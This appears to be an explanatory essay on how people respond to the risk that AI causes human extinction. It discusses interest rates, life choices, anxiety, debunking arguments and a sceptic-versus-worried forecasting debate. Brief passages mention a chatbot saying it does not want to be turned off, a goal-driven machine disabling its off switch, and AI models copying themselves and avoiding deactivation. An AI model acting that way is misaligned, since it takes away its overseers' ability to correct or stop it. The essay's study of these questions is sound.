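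These experiments come from terror management research, whose published results have replicated badly. If the experiments are right, people save partly for comfort, and one could infer little from a worried person's pension contributions about how long she expects to live. Thinking about one's own death also differs from thinking about everyone's death, which would leave nobody to inherit the money.

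### What interest rates should show

If enough people expected AI to kill everyone, or to make everyone rich, interest rates should rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, give the reasoning, which has four steps:

1. A person who lends money gives up some spending now in order to spend more later.
2. If she may be dead by then, the later spending is worth less to her, so she lends less.
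3. If she expects to be much richer by then, an extra dollar will matter less to her, so again she lends less, or borrows.
4. When fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation.

Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + g/σ, where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future (partly because they may not live to see it), *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *σ* is how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. Chow and colleagues set *σ* at 1 and *ρ* at 1%. With these values, growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% a year, their threshold for transformative AI, implies 31%.

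Extinction raises *ρ* instead. Hubinger's 10% chance over a decade is about 1% a year, so if every investor accepted it, the rate would rise only from 2% to about 3%. Rates often move that much for other reasons. In Chow and colleagues' regressions, expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in real rates. Investors could therefore take Hubinger's estimate seriously without a noticeable effect on the bond market, though a general expectation of 30% growth would be very hard to miss.

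Chow and colleagues first made the argument in an online post, when real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or the markets were radically underestimating it. Their later paper also cites Russett and Slemrod's survey of 431 people as tentative support, but misreports it as finding that fear of nuclear war went with *higher* saving, which would count against the argument.

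*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tracks US government bond yields around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading laboratories released major models. On average, yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points and were still lower 15 trading days later. Expecting doom and expecting abundance both push yields up, so yields alone don't show which one investors expect. The fall therefore suggests that investors came to think one or both less likely, or that they expected slower growth.

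In a simplified model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the average release corresponds to a drop of 0.132 percentage points in the annual chance of doom or abundance, if a change in that chance explains the whole effect. Fifteen such drops total about 2 points, so investors would have needed to start with an annual chance at least that high, unless their expectations recovered between releases. Other news may explain part of the fall in bond yields. For example, GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and frightened investors moved their money into government bonds. Averaging over 15 releases reduces the effect of such coincidences, but the sample is still small.

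Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), an economics blog post, criticizes the theory on the grounds that "economic growth" can mean new products as well as more of the old ones. Chow and colleagues accept that new products could keep people eager to spend in the future, in which case expected abundance would not raise rates, although expected extinction still would. They also accept that greater uncertainty about growth can lower rates, because people save to protect themselves against bad outcomes.

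*Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, a summary of an economic model, describes a reason to save more. If people who are wealthy when advanced AI arrives will control most of what it produces, everyone has an incentive to build up wealth before then. Someone who accepts this argument could live frugally because she takes AI very seriously.

Investors who expect doom cannot collect their winnings after it happens. They can gain only by spending more beforehand or by betting that other investors will soon share their fear. Low interest rates therefore show that few investors are counting on explosive growth, but they are weak evidence that investors feel sure of a long future.

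### Study, work and children

People change their plans when they learn they are likely to die young. Chow and colleagues review several studies of this. Huntington's disease reduces life expectancy to around 60 years, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for it were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. In another study there, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic ideas about how long they would live.

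A genetic test gives one person a nearly certain result that doctors and relatives accept, so it is a much stronger reason to drop out of college than a 10% risk from AI that everyone shares. Nobody seems to have repeated Russett and Slemrod's survey for AI, so the evidence about people who accept the risk is mainly individual cases.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he was not putting money into a retirement account because he did not expect the world to be around. Forbes reported the same year that Alice Blair had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried that AI might kill her before she could graduate. She went to work for an AI safety organisation. A former Harvard student in the same report was thinking about automation rather than extinction. He reasoned that if AI was going to end his career by 2030,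 each year at college would use up one of his few remaining working years.

Soares and Blair seem to have given up the belief that their own lives will go on, both in what they say and in how they plan. Their cases are little evidence of how often this happens, because journalists are unlikely to report on a student who accepts the risk and still hands in her essay on time. The Harvard student's reasoning also shows that someone can change plans drastically without fearing death.

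There is even less evidence about having children. Julia Wise, in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024), wondered how to bring up her own children when AI might soon make the world much better or much worse. A parent in her position might teach a child to code, or decide that a happy childhood matters more than preparation for a job that may not exist, but both choices assume that the child has some future to enjoy.

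### Distress and coping

A survey in Saudi Arabia probably overstates how much distress AI causes. In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) reported that 96% of 300 participants had a fear of death connected with AI. They recruited volunteers through social media and gave them a general questionnaire on existential anxiety, adding a phrase about recent AI development before each statement. But 143 participants said they were unaware of recent developments such as ChatGPT. At least 131 of them were counted as afraid of death, since only 12 people in the whole sample were not. It is very unlikely that technology they had not heard of caused their fear.

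Clinical reports give more detail about what people fear, but they don't show how many people fear it. In his dialogue with Meindertsma, the psychotherapist Ivanov describes clients from the AI safety community. Some worry that AI will kill their children or destroy their legacy. Others fear that they will die young, or that they and everyone they love will suffer forever. Some think their work is so important that they become too anxious to do it, which makes them more anxious. These people came to a therapist for help, so they are probably more distressed than most of their colleagues.

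Meindertsma says he had thought about AI safety for about seven years without feeling scared. After seeing GPT-4, he pictured how things could go wrong in his own life, and for about two months he cried every few days. He compares this to the grief of someone who has received a terrible diagnosis. Janoff-Bulman expected basic assumptions to break down after a traumatic event, but in his case imagining one was enough. This fits Gendler's account, since a vivid picture scared him when years of argument had not.

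Ivanov had panic attacks in 2022 after reading a conversation with LaMDA, a Google chatbot that talked about having feelings and not wanting to be turned off. Later, during a few months of poor health, he noticed he was hardly thinking about AI risk. He realised he could choose to put it out of his mind and live an acceptable life with occasional anxiety, though his opinion of the risk had not changed. A person's distress may therefore depend on how much they think about AI as well as on how dangerous they think it is.

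### Giving up some beliefs and keeping others

People can accept the risk without at once giving up all three of the beliefs PauseAI describes. The table shows what each common response appears to rely on. These are inferences from what would make each response reasonable, and real people are less consistent.

| Response | Technology can be controlled | Competent people are in charge | Life will go on |
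|---|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | Given up | Given up | Given up in words, often kept in plans |
| Compartmentalising | Given up in words | Given up in words | Kept in daily life |
| Activism | Kept, if people act in time | Given up, but governments could still respond to pressure | Uncertain, and worth fighting for |
| Leaving a job in AI | Doubted for the systems the employer is building | Given up for the employer | Doubted |

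A fatalist thinks nobody can prevent the catastrophe, so she has no reason to join a campaign. This is consistent with Billet and colleagues' finding that people who felt some personal control were more willing to support drastic measures. Fatalism is also hard to live by. A person who says everyone will be dead by 2035 and then takes out a 25-year mortgage still assumes that her own life will go on.

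Meindertsma and Ivanov discuss why compartmentalising may be especially common among people who work on AI safety. Meindertsma thinks people who can explore frightening ideas without feeling bad are more likely to conclude that AI is dangerous, but also more likely to keep that conclusion abstract. He regrets the years he spent keeping it abstract, but says he sometimes needs to hide from the truth to function. Similarly, a surgeon would probably operate worse if they felt each patient's danger as keenly as the patient's family does.

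Activists don't believe that the people in charge will handle the risk without being pushed. But a campaign for a pause still depends on governments being able to enforce one and on people being able to stop building the technology. Meindertsma says activists have to be very optimistic, because they must believe that their influence matters and that there is a way out. Ivanov, less hopefully, says he feels as if his house is on fire and it would be crazy to watch YouTube instead of trying to put it out.

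Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, left before his shares in the company had vested, according to NDTV. This is the kind of costly conduct that Levy looks for in a true believer. Fear of an early death could not by itself explain the sacrifice. If the shares would have been worth $1 million, and Coxon thought there was a 10% chance that he would not live to spend it, they would still have been worth $900,000 to him. He must also have cared about something else, such as having no part in the work or being free to warn people about it.

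Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon about the danger, stayed at Anthropic. Staying makes sense if he thinks that researchers can learn to control future systems and that the company's leaders will use what the researchers learn. So two people can share a view of the risk and still disagree about whether leaders are competent.

The employees who signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" also tried to influence the speed of AI development from inside the industry. This requires some faith that the people who run the industry will listen, and the employees may have had reason for it. ANI reported in September that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to pace the frontier and that OpenAI's, Sam Altman, had agreed. An employee who asks for what her chief executive already says he wants takes a much smaller risk than one who gives up her shares, so her signature is weaker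 evidence of how firmly she believes in the danger.

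## Whether psychology can explain away disagreement

A psychologist could explain exactly why a man believes that AI will stay under human control and still not know whether he is right. People who badly want something to be true are sometimes right. For example, a patient's tumour may well be benign even if she believes it is mainly because she wants it to be.

### Bulverism

Someone commits Bulverism by assuming that an opponent is wrong and attacking his motives instead of his argument. The writer C. S. Lewis named this mistake after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver. When Bulver's father argued that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, Bulver's mother told his father that he only said so because he was a man. Lewis read his essay on the mistake to the Oxford Socratic Club and published it in 1944, according to SuperSummary's study guide *God in the Dock*.

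Lewis objected to asking about a person's motives before checking whether the person is wrong. If a man has done his accounts and thinks he has a large bank balance, the only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to check his sums. If the sums are wrong, it makes sense to ask why he made the mistake.

Bulverism is a form of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of later experiments, and the dream is no reason to doubt it.

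People on both sides of the AI debate attribute their opponents' views to psychology. Yampolskiy lists labels that critics have given to people who worry about AI, including "crypto-religious", "technophobic" and "paranoid". He attributes some scepticism to conflicts of interest, optimism bias and the threat superintelligence poses to people's self-worth. He also points out that tobacco and oil companies denied the dangers of their products for years. That makes it reasonable to be wary of AI companies' claims, but it doesn't show that any particular researcher is wrong.

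PauseAI's intended readers have already checked the arguments for the risk to their own satisfaction and now want to know why others disagree, which is the order Lewis recommended. But PauseAI's account of the three beliefs gives an undecided reader no evidence about whether the risk is real.

### When the cause of a belief matters

The origin of a belief can still be a reason to give it up. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. A man who finds out that somebody slipped him the pill, and who has no other source for the belief, should stop relying on it, because the pill would have had the same effect if Napoleon had won. The discovery doesn't make the belief false, since Napoleon did lose.

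Philosophers call this a debunking argument. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), Guy Kahane set out its two premises. The first is that some cause explains why a person holds a belief. The second is that this cause does not track the truth, meaning roughly that it would have produced the belief even if the belief were false. If both premises hold, and the person has no independent evidence for the belief, it is unjustified.

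Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a dam is safe, and then learns that the engineer who built it believes it is safe. Her belief should reassure him only to the extent that she would be more likely to hold it if the dam were safe than if it were unsafe.

| Engineer | Would believe it if the dam were safe | Would believe it if the dam were unsafe | Inspector's new estimate that it is safe |
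|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and impartial | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Hopeful | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Certain to believe it whatever the facts | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The hopeful engineer's belief that the dam will hold is weaker evidence than the impartial engineer's, but it is still some evidence. If an engineer would believe this whatever the facts, her belief gives the inspector no evidence that the dam will hold, but her motive is not evidence that it will burst. And if she hands over her calculations, he can check them without caring much about her motives.

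### Applying the test to the three beliefs

Debunking an everyday belief requires showing what causes it. The experiments on compensatory control and terror management are too shaky to show that people believe in competent leaders or a long life because they need comfort. Most people probably acquired these beliefs from experience.

People who think machines are controllable have spent their lives using machines they could control. This experience is good evidence about lifts, because people would have noticed if emergency stops regularly failed. But they would have had the same experience with lifts and kettles whether or not anyone could control an advanced AI system, so it tells us little about AI. Someone who relies on the arguments in *AI as Normal Technology* has different reasons, which need to be checked separately.

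Confidence in the authorities often comes from clean water, safe flights and reliable electricity. These depend on officials and engineers who are good at recurring problems, and people would soon notice if they weren't. But the water would be just as clean if nobody in government knew how to stop a dangerous AI. Distrust can also be unrelated to how well leaders handle AI, since a voter who distrusts every president from the other party would distrust even one who handled it well.

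A 30-year-old expects to reach 40 because almost everyone she knows who is older did. If people often died in their thirties, she would have been to more funerals, so her experience is good evidence about ordinary causes of death. It is almost no evidence about a new cause of extinction, because her friends would have survived until now even if extinction were a year away.

All three beliefs therefore lose some of their usual support when people extend them to advanced AI, though this does not make them false. If someone stops treating lifts as evidence that AI can be controlled, she needs a better reason to believe it, but she has not learned that AI is uncontrollable.

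### The attractions of doom

Fear of extinction can also be rewarding. It can make a person's work feel very important, bring them like-minded friends, and give them the sense of knowing something most people have missed.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued this in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He thought the idea flatters clever people by making them responsible for the fate of enormous numbers of future beings, and compared belief in it to a religion. His evidence was his own observation of the technology industry. He also argued directly against the claims behind the fear instead of assuming it was mistaken.

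Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had more systematic evidence in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He read popular books by roboticists, did fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon University, and found themes familiar from ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as a flawed present world, a coming transformation and new, purified bodies. But he mainly studied optimists who hoped to live on as software. His evidence applies less well to people who expect AI to kill everyone, because they don't expect anyone to gain a new body.

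The psychologists Roland Imhoff and Pia Lamberty studied the appeal of special knowledge in 2017 and found that people who wanted to feel unique were slightly more likely to believe in conspiracies. In one experiment, they invented a story about a hidden danger in smoke detectors. People prone to conspiracy beliefs found it more convincing when they read that only a minority accepted it. Imhoff and Lamberty did not study fear of AI, which is no longer a minority concern in the United States.

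Other motives are more mundane. A safety researcher's salary depends on other people taking the danger seriously, and a company's leaders may like people to think their product is powerful enough to end the world.

If a man joined an AI safety group because he was lonely and adopted its opinions as he made friends there, his belief is little evidence that AI is dangerous. He would probably have adopted different opinions from a different group. This explanation fits Yoshua Bengio badly, because the belief made his life's work look harmful. Even when the explanation fits, anyone can check an argument without knowing who thought of it or why they believe it, including the argument that a machine with a goal has a reason to disable its off switch.

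### Long chains of events

Sceptics give reasons about the world, not about their own comfort. In a passage quoted by Yampolskiy, Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, objects that doomsday scenarios need "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any of which could fail. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week debate between 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Three of the sceptics named this objection as their main disagreement with the other side.

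If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability is only about 3% (0.5⁵). But one of the worried participants noted that people on that side make the same calculation for survival. If survival requires five things to go right, each with a 50% chance, humanity has only about a 3% chance of surviving. Both calculations are correct, so we can't use the arithmetic to decide which outcome to treat as the default.

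The steps may also make one another more likely. If the first has a 50% chance, and each of the other four has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 20% (0.5 × 0.8⁴).

### Failed predictions

Sceptics also point to earlier false alarms. One participant in the debate mentioned Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many of them stored the year as two digits. Among many other examples, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and Harold Camping, an American preacher, announced that the world would end on 21 October 2011.

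Suppose someone knows only that a new warning is a prophecy of doom and that the last 100 such prophecies failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives the new one a 1 in 102 chance of coming true, or about 1%. That is a good reason to start with a low estimate, though one of the sceptics said that even 1% would be a high risk.

She should then consider how the new warning differs from the old ones. Camping calculated his date from the Bible, so his failure is hardly relevant to an argument about machines. Ehrlich looked at population and food supplies but underestimated how much farmers would increase their yields. His failure is more relevant, because people who warn about AI may also underestimate how well others will respond. One of the worried participants, summarising the sceptics' case, suggested a closer comparison with long theoretical arguments that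 have vague concepts and no direct evidence, which are often wrong whatever their subject.

Some alarms also prove false because people act on them. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and little went wrong. But countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, so Y2K probably supports the sceptics on balance.

People who fear extinction also reply that nobody can observe the past extinction of their own species. Imagine 1,000 planets, on each of which prophets have made ten separate predictions of extinction. If the prophets know nothing and no extinction occurs, all 1,000 planets survive. If each prediction has a 20% chance of coming true, about 107 survive (1,000 × 0.8¹⁰). In both cases, historians on every surviving planet will find that all ten predictions failed.

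If a historian takes her own existence for granted, this record cannot help her tell good prophets from bad ones. But she might instead treat her survival as evidence that the prophets knew nothing, since it was about nine times as likely in that case (1,000 planets compared with 107). The philosopher John Leslie supported this reasoning with the example of a prisoner who survives because every member of a large firing squad misses. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason in such cases.

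This reply also covers only a few of the failed forecasts. The famines Ehrlich predicted and the predicted Y2K crashes would have left plenty of witnesses, so the fact that they didn't happen is ordinary evidence that the forecasts were wrong.

Humanity's long survival is better evidence about old dangers than new ones. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated in 2019 that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, since humans have existed for about 200,000 years. They concluded that this estimate was unlikely to change much when they accounted for the fact that no one could observe a past in which humans had died out. But those 200,000 years of exposure to volcanoes and asteroids include only a few years with capable AI.

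### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues ran their debate for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Participants argued online and in video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

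The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answer to this and some related questions.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
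| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Missing information does not explain the gap well. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments much as the other group would have, yet their median forecasts had hardly moved closer. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously. These three were updating in the ordinary way on new information about how leaders behave.

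So little change may not be unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's forecasts. The question that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%. Yet the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

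Part of the reason is mathematical. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Sceptics said real demonstrations would move them more than theory. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was such a demonstration, though one attack does not establish all three abilities.

Each group said it would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. Worried participants thought there was a 20% chance that at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If that happened, the median worried participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people expect those whose reasoning they trust to change their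 minds only for good reasons.

The debate gives little support to the idea that sceptics are protecting a comforting belief. The sceptics spent longer on the subject than the worried group did, although they had extra reading and the organisers paid participants by the hour. They also put the chance of severe harm from AI over a thousand years at 30%, which someone who needed to believe that everything will turn out well would be unlikely to do. Superforecasters don't usually have careers in AI to protect, so the suspicion that a salary can shape a belief applies more naturally to the safety researchers on the other side.

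Sceptics used two of PauseAI's three beliefs as arguments, saying that engineers would probably solve the problem of control and that society would add safeguards as the danger grew. These beliefs may have begun as unexamined assumptions, but they no longer were after 80 hours of debate.

Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether motives played a part, but they noticed deeper differences in outlook. Sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the team's shorter account from the Forecasting Research Institute, adds that sceptics met deadlines more often and may be more conscientious, but nobody measured participants' personalities.

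The medians come from only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so they don't represent any wider group. Some answers also changed with more thought. When worried participants spent about ten minutes on a question about AI killing growing numbers of people in two separate events, most thought such events would make existential catastrophe more likely. After an hour's thought, the median participant said the events would make it less likely.

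### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied people who had never agreed to debate each other. They used AI models to extract arguments about AI from long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs.

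The models then searched for the root of each disagreement, a difference that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. The table compares types of root disagreement with types of claim the speakers made. Definitions account for the small remainder.

| Type of claim | Example | Share of claims | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | Whether good AIs could contain a bad one | 28.6% | 40.1% |
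| Forecast | Whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | Whether people have always found countermeasures to new technology | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Whether the benefits would justify the risk | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. More generally, optimists and pessimists divided over whether AI's makers design it and can therefore predict it, or whether its abilities emerge in ways they cannot foresee. This is close to the dispute over whether AI is a controllable tool.

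Koçak and colleagues also found that pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on an average of 5.85 claims, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. These conclusions covered all kinds of effects, including those on jobs and relationships. The interviews give little support to Shermer's suggestion that pessimists rely on much longer chains of reasoning, but the number of claims is only a rough guide to how many separate things must go wrong.

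The models had to fill in at least one unstated claim for 76% of the conclusions, and they could have filled some in wrongly. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Podcast guests are also more practised at giving reasons than most people, so a nurse who dismisses the warning might do so for reasons that never come up in these interviews.

Both studies suggest that informed people disagree about AI mainly because they expect different things to happen. Neither rules out that motives shape those expectations through wishful thinking. Nobody can check yet whether AI will improve slowly, so an investor can believe the forecast that favors his shares, and a campaigner the one that helps her cause. Koçak and colleagues assume only that speakers are trying to be coherent, not that they are honest or know why they believe what they say.

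The questions that Rosenberg and colleagues asked about 2030 will eventually provide a better test. There would be good evidence that motives shaped the forecasts of people with money or reputations at stake if those people were wrong mostly in the direction that suited them, while people with nothing at stake were wrong about equally in both directions.
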